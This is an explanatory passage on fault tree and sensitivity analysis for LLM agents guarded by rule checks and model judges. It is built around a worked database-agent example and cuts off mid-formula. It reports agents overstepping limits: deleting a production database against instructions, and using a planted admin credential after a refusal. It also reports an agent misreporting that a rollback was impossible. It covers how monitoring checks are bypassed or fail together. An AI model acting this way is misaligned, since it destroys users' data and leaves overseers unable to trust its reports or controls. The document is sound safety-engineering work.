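# Fault tree analysis and sensitivity analysis for governed autonomous systems

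## What fault trees and sensitivity analysis measure

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for working out how a system can reach one specified unwanted outcome, and how probable that outcome is. The analyst starts with the outcome, such as the loss of a spacecraft or the deletion of a company's records, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it. Given a probability for each smaller fault, the analyst can compute the probability of the outcome. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. For a fault tree, it shows which of the smaller faults' probabilities largely determine the probability of the outcome.

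Engineers devised fault trees for nuclear missiles and later applied them to aircraft, power plants and spacecraft. According to *PFL* (2023), a paper on a formal logic for fault trees, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require them, as does ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Software agents that act on live systems raise a similar problem because they too operate behind several imperfect protections.

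### The system as a pipeline

An agent here is a program built around a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as working in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again. A governed autonomous system chooses and takes actions itself, within limits enforced by checks, human oversight and means of recovery. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "governed" for settings in which one organisation controls the configuration and deployment of every agent.

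A fault tree models such a system as a pipeline. The agent proposes an action, such as a change to a live database. One or more checks, which are runtime controls that can stop a proposed action, then examine it. Some checks are fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. Others are judges, which are language models that read the action and return a verdict. If every check passes the action, an executor, usually ordinary software with no discretion, carries it out. People supervise the system and can halt the agent or restore what it has damaged.

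*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, implements the middle of this pipeline. Its checks intercept each call the agent proposes to an outside tool and pass it, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the check permanently blocks the call and alerts a human, who receives the full history. Restoration comes last and is limited because some harms are irreversible once an action has run. For this reason, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) favours intervention before execution over filtering afterwards.

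### Why serious failures are compound

In a pipeline like this, a mistake by the agent does no damage if at least one check catches it. Serious harm therefore requires both a mistake and the failure of every protection against it.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent's prompt warned against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but no check enforced that instruction.

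The remaining causes lay with Railway, the cloud provider. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the company's version of events. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that opened the entire account, although Railway also offered narrower tokens. Railway's API deleted data immediately, whereas its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. The deletion also extended to the backups, which then appeared unavailable. Railway recovered the data, after two days according to Computing.

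Either a token confined to the staging environment or a delay before deletion would have prevented the loss. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Railway more than the agent, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes him telling readers that "this isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API".

*The CASE Framework* (2026) classifies public incidents involving agents by the layers of control concerned. It reports that 83% of them involved mechanisms beyond the reach of its first layer, the controls around a single agent, even where a first-layer control could have interrupted the sequence. This is consistent with harm requiring several protections to fail, since any one of them would then have prevented the harm if it had worked. However, the 83% describes only harm that was not prevented. Public records rarely include errors that a check caught, so incident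 counts can't show how often protections fail.

### A tree of three events

The top event of a fault tree is the unwanted outcome being analyzed. The basic events are the faults at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst assigns probabilities to and does not break down further. Logic gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

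Suppose the top event is that an agent with a single check executes a harmful action. Three basic events are enough for a first tree, with round numbers chosen for illustration:

- A: the agent proposes a harmful action (1 proposal in 100).
- B: the check would misjudge that action and pass it (1 in 10).
- C: the check is not running when the action arrives (1 in 50).

The top event occurs if A occurs together with B or C. B and C therefore feed an OR gate, whose output joins A at an AND gate. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) uses the same structure as an elementary example.

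The probability at the OR gate is about 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. The exact figure is 0.118, because addition double-counts cases where both events occur, but the difference hardly matters when the probabilities are small. The probability at the AND gate is 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.0012, or 12 harmful executions in every 10,000 proposals. An agent that makes 1,000 proposals a day would do damage roughly once a day.

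The tree can reveal weak points in a design before anyone estimates probabilities. Its minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the top event, are {A, B} and {A, C}. Each contains two events, so no single fault can cause the top event. If the agent could reach the executor without passing the check, A alone would be a cut set and the weakest point of the design.

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Checks on agents do not always meet this condition. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran a set of fixed rules and several judges on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, together they would have missed about 1.1%, but they missed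 5.2%. The rules paired with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. At least on these test actions, adding a second judge reduced misses much less than multiplication predicts, so a fault tree that multiplies the judges' miss rates will underestimate how often both miss the same action.

### What sensitivity analysis adds

The analyst changes one input at a time and recomputes to find out which input produced the result of 0.0012 and which would be worth improving.

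| Basic event | Probability | Top event if this probability halves | Top event if this event never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent proposes a harmful action | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| B: check would misjudge it | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| C: check is not running | 0.02 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

A team that spent a month halving the check's downtime would barely reduce the risk, whereas spending that month on the check's accuracy would remove about two fifths of it. Effort also matters, so if improving uptime takes an afternoon and improving accuracy takes a year, the team may sensibly start with uptime.

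The same exercise shows which estimate most needs better measurement. Suppose B and C are equally uncertain, and each could be anywhere from half to three times its stated value. Varying B alone moves the top event's probability between 0.0007 and 0.0032, while varying C alone moves it only between 0.0011 and 0.0016. Further testing should therefore start with B, the check's miss rate.

Stamatelatos and colleagues estimate that in many fault trees only a tenth to a fifth of the basic events have much effect on the result. That estimate comes mostly from experience with hardware and may not hold for agents, for which measured inputs are still scarce. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), for example, assigns success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to three layers of protection around a caregiving robot, partly to examine what happens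 if one layer weakens, and calls the figures illustrative. Analysts can use such calculations to compare designs long before they can defend the absolute numbers.

A fault tree covers a single top event and only the causes the analyst considered realistic. Sensitivity analysis varies the numbers in that tree, so it cannot measure the effect of a fault the analyst left out.

### Faults, failures and deliberate choices

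The word "fault" covers more than component failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain it with a relay, an electrical switch that should close when it receives a voltage. If the voltage arrives and the relay stays open, the relay has failed. If another component sends the voltage at the wrong moment and the relay closes, the relay has worked correctly, but its closing is still a fault because it puts the circuit in an unwanted state. Their second example is a drawbridge that rises without warning because its operator gave the command too early. The bridge responded correctly to the command, and the operator is part of the system under analysis.

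This distinction matters for autonomous systems because much of what goes wrong involves no broken part. Railway's interface received an authenticated request to delete a volume and deleted it, as it would have for a human engineer's script. A list of component failures would have omitted that event, but a fault tree can include it if the analyst asks when correct behaviour would be harmful.

Faults also differ in whether they arise at random or are chosen on purpose. Random faults, such as a valve corroding or a model misreading an unusual request, arise without regard to the defences. If the future resembles the past, their frequency in a sample is a fair guide to their probability. That no longer holds when someone chooses the fault. If a check misses one harmful action in ten, an adaptive attacker, someone who observes the defences and chooses the fault accordingly, will look for the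 one it misses. The 1 in 10 in the small tree above therefore applies only to accidental faults. For the same reason, Yang limits the results on judges and rules to actions that nobody had adapted to the checks, and notes that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to get past all of them.

### Origins and neighbouring methods

In lecture slides, Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with developing fault tree analysis around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile; a Boeing manual gives the year as 1962. David Haasl of Boeing saw the method's wider value in 1963, and the company later applied it to the whole missile. Three trees were enough for an overview, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a launch caused by a fault.

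The nuclear power industry took up the method next. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. A review group criticised the study but recommended wider use of its methods. The commission had meanwhile begun a course on these methods, and Haasl was one of the teachers. The course text became the *Fault Tree Handbook* of Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which was the leading technical guide for two decades.

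NASA, by contrast, moved away from quantified risk assessment. NASA's own guide to risk assessment gives an account, introduced with "Legend has it", that someone early in the Apollo programme calculated the probability of landing astronauts on the moon and returning them safely, and the result was so discouraging that the agency gave up quantified risk. The details deserve some caution, but the retreat itself is better supported. Slides from NASA (2018) also describe quantitative risk assessment as ruled out until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The agency later resumed using it, and in 2002 published the handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues, with William Vesely, first author of the 1981 volume, as lead author.

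Several other methods address related problems. An event tree runs forwards from one initiating event, through the successes and failures that might follow, to a range of possible outcomes. Failure mode and effects analysis examines the effects of each part's failures, but it takes failures one at a time and so misses the combinations that matter most in a protected system. *Risk Structures* (2019), which proposes a framework for modelling risk in autonomous machines, reviews these methods alongside a newer one, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). STPA starts from a model of who or what controls each process and identifies commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked. It is best suited to cases like that of the operator who raises the drawbridge too early.

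## Defining the failure and building the tree

Stamatelatos and colleagues divide a fault tree analysis into eight steps. In the first five, the analyst defines the purpose, the top event, the scope, the level of detail, and the ground rules for naming and modelling events. Only then does the analyst construct the tree, evaluate it and interpret the results. Stamatelatos and colleagues report a surprising number of trees with the wrong top event, built by analysts who thought their definition was right and never checked it with the decision maker.

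The worked example from here on is a database agent that proposes changes to a company's live database. A rule check and two judges examine each proposal, and an executor runs the changes they approve. On-call engineers can halt the agent and restore data from backups.

### Stating the top event

Nobody can compute the probability that "the agent misbehaves", because the phrase covers both a rude status message and a deleted customer table. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend writing down what success means and defining failure as anything short of it. A cooling system might succeed if at least two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, and fail otherwise. A database's owner might want it to contain only authorised changes, but accept a destructive mistake if the data are restored within an hour. It takes several drafts to get from "misbehaves" to a definition this specific.

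| Draft of the top event | Problem |
|---|---|
| The agent misbehaves. | Includes trivial faults and gives no test of whether one has occurred. |
| The agent deletes data. | Includes deletions that users requested and omits destructive overwriting. |
| An unauthorised destructive change takes effect. | Treats a change that an engineer undoes in a minute like one that lasts for days. |
| An unauthorised destructive change takes effect and is not reversed within an hour. | Usable once the analyst defines the terms and chooses a unit of exposure. |

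The time limit in the top event determines which incidents count. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises three cases in which coding agents deleted live databases: one on the Replit platform in July 2025, one at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, and the PocketOS deletion. The data was recovered in all three cases. A top event defined as permanent loss would therefore exclude them all, while one defined as loss lasting more than an hour would include at least PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, which waited a day for its data. The choice of limit is a business judgement, and a rental firm with customers at the counter might choose ten minutes.

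"Unauthorised" can mean outside both the user's task and any standing permission. "Takes effect" is harder to define. Kaya and colleagues list a class of delayed damage, such as a retention setting that deletes old records later. If the hour starts when the agent changes the setting, it may end before any records are deleted. Starting the hour at the first loss of data avoids this.

The probability also needs a unit, such as per action, per hour or per year. A rate of 0.001 per action means about one event a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, but one in nearly three years for one that takes a single action a day. Checks examine actions one by one, so "per action" suits the database agent. The units of the inputs must also be compatible. Multiplying harmful proposals per hour by failed restorations per year gives a number with no useful meaning. At an AND gate, one input can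 be the frequency of an event, and the others should be fractions of the times that event happens.

Wrongly blocking a legitimate change is a different failure and needs its own tree. Reducing one failure can increase the other. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a pipe with two valves in a row. Either valve can cut off water that someone needs, but unwanted water gets through only if both valves let it pass. Similarly, any one check can block a legitimate change, but a harmful change has to get past all of them. Adding a third judge would stop more harmful changes but also block more legitimate ones.

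### Setting the boundary

Vesely and colleagues use a telephone to show how a system's boundary depends on the failure being analysed. If the owner can't hear the bell from the far end of the house, the system to analyse is little more than the telephone itself. If the line crackles, the system also includes the wires outside.

The causes identified for the PocketOS deletion also depend on the system boundary. If the boundary includes only the agent and its prompt, the only cause is the agent's decision. If it also includes the cloud provider, the causes include the overly broad token and the API's immediate deletion, both of which someone could have removed.

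For the database agent, the boundary includes the agent, the three checks, the configuration that sends actions to them, the executor, the engineers and the backups. It excludes employees who delete tables by hand, outages at the cloud provider and anyone who deliberately manipulates the agent. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise including in the tree whatever is at the boundary and its assumed state, for example "cloud storage available". A later analyst can then see the assumption and develop it into a branch if necessary.

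The tree also needs a boundary in time. Vesely and colleagues treat an aircraft that has lost one of its four engines as a new system, and do the same for any system after a design change. Replacing an agent's model is such a change. Reid and colleagues want any agent re-tested after a software update, because a new model version can alter the behaviour of the whole system. The tree's scope should therefore specify the versions of the model, the prompt and the rules.

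### Working down one step at a time

For each event, the analyst looks for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. Causes are immediate if no step is skipped between them and the event. When no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or no water arriving at it. An analyst who went straight to "the water company has shut off the main" would miss the blocked tap. The causes are sufficient if, joined by their gate, they always produce the event, and necessary if nothing else can produce it.

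For the database agent, the top event occurs when an unauthorised destructive change takes effect and people fail to reverse it in time. These two conditions go under an AND gate. Stamatelatos and colleagues' Complete-the-Gate Rule requires the analyst to define all the inputs to a gate before developing any of them. Without it, a team could spend weeks on the agent's mistakes and never analyse recovery.

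The change takes effect if the agent proposes it and no check stops it. There are two ways for no check to stop it. Either a configuration error routes the action around all the checks, or the action reaches them and they all miss it. The second of these requires a miss by the rule check and by both judges. Since one AND gate sits directly above another at the top, the analyst can merge them:

```
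An unauthorised destructive change takes effect
and is not reversed within an hour
└─ AND
   ├─ A: the agent proposes the change
   ├─ B: people fail to halt the agent and restore the data in time
   └─ No check stops the change
      └─ OR
         ├─ C: a configuration error routes it around every check
         └─ Every check misses it
            └─ AND
               ├─ R:  the rule check misses it
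               ├─ J1: the first judge misses it
               └─ J2: the second judge misses it
```

In symbols, Top = A AND B AND (C OR (R AND J1 AND J2)). B and C have different meanings here than in the earlier three-event tree. All values below are illustrative, although the miss rates are close to those in Yang's test of rules and judges.

| Basic event | Probability | Fraction of what |
|---|---|---|
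| A: agent proposes an unauthorised destructive change | 0.001 | All actions the agent proposes |
| B: people fail to halt and restore in time | 0.05 | Such changes that take effect |
| C: configuration error bypasses every check | 0.002 | Such changes that the agent proposes |
| R: rule check misses the change | 0.13 | Such changes that reach the checks |
| J1: first judge misses the change | 0.10 | Such changes that reach the checks |
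| J2: second judge misses the change | 0.10 | Such changes that reach the checks |

The tree has no event for the executor, even though the change can't take effect unless the executor works. A well-timed crash could save the database, but the analyst doesn't assume one will happen. Under what Stamatelatos and colleagues call the No Miracles Rule, the analyst assumes that a component works normally if doing so passes the fault on. A check that works normally would block the fault, so the tree must show how the check fails.

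Each event also needs a precise description of the fault and the conditions in which it occurs. "Judge fails" could mean a crash, a wrong verdict or a slow reply. "The first judge receives an unauthorised destructive change and returns a verdict of safe" is much less ambiguous. Events between gates need the same precision. Stamatelatos and colleagues regard a gate connected directly to another, with no described event between them, as a sign of sloppy analysis.

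The analyst stops dividing events at the level where good data exist. A valve has over a hundred parts, but engineers usually have failure records for valves and not for the parts. Likewise, the analyst could split J1 into causes such as misreading the statement or overlooking an earlier instruction, but a test set normally yields one miss rate for the whole judge. However, the tree has to go deep enough to show shared dependencies, such as a model provider that both judges call.

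### Primary, secondary and command faults

When an event concerns a single component, such as "the first judge does not stop the change", Stamatelatos and colleagues put an OR gate beneath it and look for three kinds of cause.

A primary fault occurs in conditions the component was designed for. A pressure tank that bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld has a primary fault. So does a judge that approves a plainly worded command to delete the customer table if its developers had tested it on many similar commands.

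A secondary fault occurs when a component fails under conditions it wasn't designed for, such as a tank bursting above its rated pressure. A judge tested on single statements might pass a 3,000-line migration script with one destructive line in the middle. A rule check written for SQL might match nothing in a MongoDB command, because MongoDB uses a different query language.

In a command fault, a component works correctly but follows a wrong instruction or acts at the wrong time or place. At DataTalks.Club, the agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure, to destroy the resources described in an out-of-date state file. Terraform carried out the command and deleted the live database along with its automated snapshots.

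Command faults also include a component that does nothing because no signal reaches it. Event C is a fault of this kind, because the checks work but the action never reaches them. An analyst who considered only how each check might misjudge an action would identify R, J1 and J2 but miss C.

Secondary faults need more attention in agents than in hardware. Stamatelatos and colleagues list an optional ground rule that leaves out conditions the component was not designed to operate in. That rule works for a tank with a pressure rating, but a judge has no such rating, and Reid and colleagues warn that small changes in the wording of an input can dramatically alter a language model's performance. The analyst therefore has to set the limits, perhaps as the statement types, lengths and database languages in the judge's test set, and measure how many live actions fall outside them. If many do, the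 analyst should give them a separate event with its own miss rate.

### Conditions and order

AND and OR gates cover most trees, but a variant called the INHIBIT gate is also useful for agents. At this gate, a single fault produces the output only if a stated condition holds. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a rubber seal, which fails from cold only if the temperature is below the point where the rubber stops being pliable. Similarly, dropping a database table might cause permanent loss only if no snapshot exists.

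That condition depends partly on the database software. By default, Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. Kaya and colleagues ran small language models as agents on tasks with hidden hazards, and none of their 432 trials on Cassandra in its default setup ended in permanent loss of protected rows. An INHIBIT gate is calculated like an AND gate, but drawing it separately shows that the snapshot is missing because of a setting, not because something broke.

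A PRIORITY AND gate registers a failure only if its inputs occur in a stated order. If the backup job stops on Monday and the agent deletes a table on Tuesday, the latest data are lost. If the deletion comes first and the engineers restore the table before the backup job stops, nothing is lost. An ordinary AND gate would count both sequences as failures.

Careful wording can often replace the special gate. Stamatelatos and colleagues model an explosion after a fuel leak with an ordinary AND gate, describing each event as "given" the events before it. B is likewise defined as people failing to restore the data, given that the change has taken effect. This wording shows the order of events but not how long they last. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, part of the responsible AI guidance from Australia's science agency, CSIRO, lists difficulty capturing time as a drawback of the method. The one-hour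 limit is part of B's definition, so the tree can't distinguish engineers who needed 61 minutes from engineers who never noticed.

### Entering human error

B is a failure of detection and recovery. It has two possible causes, which would go under an OR gate: nobody notices the change within the hour, or somebody does but the restoration fails or takes too long. A single value for B is adequate if the only data come from drills that time the whole response.

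The engineers' knowledge of the damage may depend on the agent that caused it. After the Replit deletion, the agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked. In at least 20% of the damaging trials run by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. The models were small, so the figure may not apply to stronger agents. Still, engineers who rely on the agent's report are likely to have a higher B than those with a separate alarm, and a drill that tells them what happened will underestimate their B.

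C is also usually a human error, made during testing or maintenance. For example, an engineer switches off the checks to debug a release and forgets to turn them back on. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a human error its own event whenever it can disable two or more components. If the error were instead included as a small addition to each of the three miss rates, the AND gate would multiply those additions together as if three engineers had independently forgotten three switches, and the error's contribution would almost vanish.

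They recommend leaving out errors of commission, in which a person does something unforeseen, because the possibilities are almost unlimited. Applying that advice to an agent would remove event A, since many of an agent's harmful proposals are unforeseen actions. The database tree therefore defines A by its effect on the data instead of listing actions. The analyst can still use a list to test the definition, by checking whether A includes each of the 22 mistakes that Kaya and colleagues compiled from real incidents, an earlier benchmark and their own hazard scenarios. These range from dropped tables to updates of too many rows and commands meant for the staging area that ran on live data.

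### Cutting feedback loops

Agents and checks often influence each other. For example, a check blocks a proposal and returns a reason, the agent revises the proposal, and the check examines it again. A fault tree can't include this loop directly, because an event in the tree can't be its own cause. The agent's fault would depend on the check's response, which would depend on the agent's earlier fault, and so on.

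Stamatelatos and colleagues cut the loop by tracing a faulty signal back only to the internal failures of the component that sent it. For example, under the event "the agent proposes a harmful change because the check sent misleading feedback", the branch may include a defect in the check, but not feedback that was misleading because of something the agent had submitted earlier. In the database tree, the unit of exposure cuts the loop, because each revised proposal counts as a new action and goes through the tree from the beginning.

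This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a revised proposal is no more dangerous than a first one. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a table and gave the agents restricted permissions. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the credential and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential. After a refusal, an agent can evidently take a different and worse kind of action. If this pattern appears in the logs, the analyst can count exposure per task instead of per action, or add a separate event for what the agent does after a refusal.

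### Using incident lists to find missing branches

Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest testing a tree for gaps by checking whether it includes each recorded failure and, if not, asking why. Agents have a short history, but several teams have begun to collect examples of agent failures.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, derived 23 failure modes from 150 incidents in live systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 incidents from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident had to have a documented root cause and to have either affected users or triggered an alert to on-call staff. Two researchers coded the incidents separately and then grouped the codes. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.84 (1 is perfect), but it was measured after they had reconciled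 their differences twice, so two new coders would probably agree less.

The modes fall into five categories: information retrieval (25.3% of incidents), text generation (20.7%), tools (19.3%), coordination of components (orchestration, 18.7%), and passing of data between them (integration, 16.0%). Applying several of these modes to the database agent reveals gaps in the tree.

| Failure mode | Possible form in the database agent | Place in the tree |
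|---|---|---|
| Timeout cascade | A judge doesn't answer, and the system lets the action through | Missing, because J1 and J2 cover only wrong verdicts |
| Permission escalation through a tool | The agent obtains access that avoids the checks | Missing, because C covers only configuration errors |
| Type error between components | A judge's correct verdict changes on its way to the executor | Missing |
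| Breaking change in a tool's format | The rule check no longer recognises the commands it should block | In R, but the old miss rate no longer applies |
| Endless retries | The agent submits the same change many times | No new event, but more actions exposed to risk |

The worked example keeps its six basic events so that the calculations stay short. A tree for a real system should add the missing events.

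The incidents also cast doubt on the 0.05 estimate for B. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. Teams took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Most of the systems weren't database agents, but only the crash average falls within the one-hour limit. A dropped table would probably break an application and alert someone, but an update that puts wrong prices on a tenth of the orders might not. For such changes, B could be much closer to 1 than to 0.05.

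Reid and colleagues selected six failure modes for multiple agents under one organisation's control, drawing on research into language models and multi-agent systems. They illustrated the modes with invented examples and did not count incidents, and they describe the six as a foundation rather than a complete catalogue. In cascading reliability failures, one agent's mistake passes unquestioned to the next. Communication failures occur when agents misread each other. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail at the same time, while conformity bias leads agents to reinforce one another's errors. An agent with a deficient theory of mind misjudges what other agents know or intend, and mixed motives lead agents with separate goals to work against each other.

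The database system has only one agent that acts, but its judges are also language models, so some of these modes apply. Monoculture collapse would make both judges miss the same change, and the tree has no event for this. Conformity bias could have the same effect if the second judge sees the first one's verdict before giving its own. A cascading failure could start when the agent misdescribes its change and the judges accept the description. Mixed motives have no obvious place in the tree until a second agent with its own task begins changing the database.

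Both lists miss some human failures. Paul and Nandy leave out organisational failures such as too few staff on call, and Reid and colleagues concentrate on how agents interact with each other. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers failures between agents and people, using 695 incidents from two public databases, and is a better source of branches for B. For the software around the model, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah et al., 2026) sorts 385 real faults into 34 types.

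Checklists built from security tests have a different bias. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 publicly disclosed events, 92 of which were safety failures that no adversary triggered. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark they compared with the registry, start with an attacker, so a team that relied on it would find no such failures.

None of these lists supplies probabilities. Kumar and colleagues point out that a registry of disclosed events has no count of the agent runs that produced them. Paul and Nandy's 19.3% for tools is a share of known incidents, so it can't be used as the probability that a tool fails. An analyst also can't build a tree by joining the items. Stamatelatos and colleagues object to assembling trees from tables of component failures because such tables don't show how the failures combine. As with any other cause, the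 analyst has to find the event each item would immediately produce and place the item under that event, or record why it lies outside the boundary.

### Common construction errors

The most serious omission from a tree is a bypass. Without C, the tree would show three checks between the agent and the database and no way around them. The sign of this omission is that every combination of faults leading to the top event includes a miss by a check. To look for bypasses, the analyst can list every credential and interface that can change the database and identify those that don't go through the checks. The access token at PocketOS was a bypass, and so was the credential that Kaya and colleagues planted, which the agents found in the database.

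Another error is to draw one shared service as two events. A tree for PocketOS might have put "live data lost" and "backup lost" under an AND gate, as though both would rarely happen together. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the backups were on the same volume as the data, so one call deleted both. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe how naming alone can cause this error. If one failure appears under two names, the calculation treats it as two, and an AND gate makes a single fault look like an unlikely double one. Two events that share a host, a supplier or a password are worth checking. If repairing one would also repair the other, they should have the same name wherever they appear in the tree.

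Analysts may also assume that a check or a means of recovery covers actions it doesn't. For example, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo deletions, but in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum, an employee told a user that this did not cover a volume deleted through the API on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. At the time, a fault tree that included the 48-hour period as protection against an agent using the API would have been wrong. It would be more accurate now, since Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has extended the delay to API deletions.

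Permissions can be misleading in the same way. Kaya and colleagues tested restricted roles that stopped agents from dropping tables but, on most databases, still let them delete the rows. Comparing logs exposes many such gaps. If the executor ran 10,000 changes last month and a judge recorded 9,200 verdicts, at least 800 changes never reached that judge, so its miss rate doesn't apply to them.

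## Computing the probability of the top event

Once each basic event in the tree has a probability, the analyst uses Boolean algebra to reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, then applies probability formulas to combine the numbers. Skipping the algebra and multiplying upwards gate by gate gives a wrong answer whenever the same event appears in more than one place, even in a small tree.

### Deriving the minimal cut sets

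In fault tree algebra, a plus sign means OR and a dot means AND. The analyst writes one equation for each gate and replaces each intermediate event with its causes until only basic events remain. For the database agent, let G1 be "no check stops the change" and G2 be "every check misses it":

```
Top = A · B · G1
G1  = C + G2
G2  = R · J1 · J2

Substitute for G1:   Top = A · B · (C + G2)
Multiply out:        Top = A · B · C  +  A · B · G2
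Substitute for G2:   Top = A · B · C  +  A · B · R · J1 · J2
```

Each product in the last line is a minimal cut set: its events together cause the top event, but would not if any one were removed. In {A, B, C}, the agent proposes a harmful change, a configuration error lets it bypass the checks, and people fail to reverse it. In {A, B, R, J1, J2}, the change reaches all three checks and they all miss it.

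Most real trees need two more rules, because events repeat. X · X = X, since an event that has occurred doesn't need to occur twice. X + X · Y = X, since a combination isn't minimal if part of it is enough. Suppose both judges call the same model provider, and the system lets a change through when a judge doesn't answer. An outage at the provider, M, then disables both judges:

```
(J1 + M) · (J2 + M) = J1·J2 + J1·M + J2·M + M·M
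                    = J1·J2 + J1·M + J2·M + M
                    = J1·J2 + M
```

The tree gains the cut set {A, B, R, M}, in which a single outage, M, replaces the two judges' separate misses. If M has a probability of 0.01, each judge fails to stop the change with a probability of 0.109, and both fail with a probability of 0.0199. Multiplying the two judges' probabilities at the gate gives only 0.012, because it treats their failures as independent when the same outage affects both.

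Cut sets also help to check the tree itself. In the tutorial *Cut Set Analysis*, Weglian (2026) recommends confirming that every listed set would cause the top event, then looking for what is missing, such as a known single point of failure or an expected symmetry. The two judges have the same role in the database tree, so a cut set that contained J1 without J2 would need an explanation.

### Reading cut sets before using numbers

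The length of a cut set is the number of events that must occur together to cause the top event. A set with one event is a single point of failure, and *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) treats small sets in general as signs of vulnerability. Every cut set in the database tree has at least three events. The shorter set includes only one fault in the checking stage, the bypass, while the longer one includes three. An engineer could reasonably start with the bypass before estimating any probabilities.

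A and B appear in both sets, so preventing either one would prevent the top event. A minimal path set is a smallest group of basic events whose absence rules out the top event. The database tree has five: {A}, {B}, {C, R}, {C, J1} and {C, J2}. A perfect rule check would not prevent the top event on its own, because a change can still go around it.

The number of events in a cut set is only a rough guide to its probability. Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of a fire protection system that fails if there is no water (probability 0.001), if the nozzles are blocked (0.002), or if two sensors fail together (0.2 and 0.1). The sensor set needs two events, but its probability is 0.02, ten times that of blocked nozzles. Their method finds the most probable set by solving an optimisation problem instead of listing every set, and it handles trees with thousands of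 nodes in seconds.

### The database agent's baseline result

The worked example needs only two formulas. At an AND gate, P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X), which becomes P(X) × P(Y) if the events are independent. At an OR gate, P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y). The subtraction is needed because P(X) + P(Y) counts P(X and Y) twice.

| Event | Calculation, assuming independence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
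| Every check misses the change | 0.13 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.0013 |
| No check stops the change | 0.002 + 0.0013 − (0.002 × 0.0013) | 0.0032974 |
| Top event | 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.0032974 | 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ |

The top event occurs about once in six million actions. The bypass set contributes 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ and the set of three misses contributes 0.65 × 10⁻⁷, so the bypass accounts for about 60% of the risk. The inputs are illustrative, and the extra digits only make the arithmetic easier to follow. The 0.0013 is probably too low, since the judges in Yang's test missed the same actions far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

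If the agent takes a million actions a year, the expected number of top events is 1,000,000 × 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.165 a year, or about one every six years. The probability of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 1.65 × 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, which is very close to 1 − e^(−0.165), or 15%. The two figures are similar here but differ more as the number of actions grows. At ten million actions a year, the expected number is 1.65 and the probability of at least one event is 81%.

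The 15% also assumes that actions are independent, which isn't true of configuration errors. If someone switches the checks off for an afternoon, thousands of consecutive actions bypass them. As long as C still averages 0.002, the expected number of events stays at 0.165, but the events cluster, so more years pass without any and the years that do have them have more on average.

### Approximations for larger trees

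With many cut sets, the OR formula becomes inclusion-exclusion. For three sets, the analyst adds their probabilities, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the overlap of all three:

```
P(S1 or S2 or S3) = P(S1) + P(S2) + P(S3)
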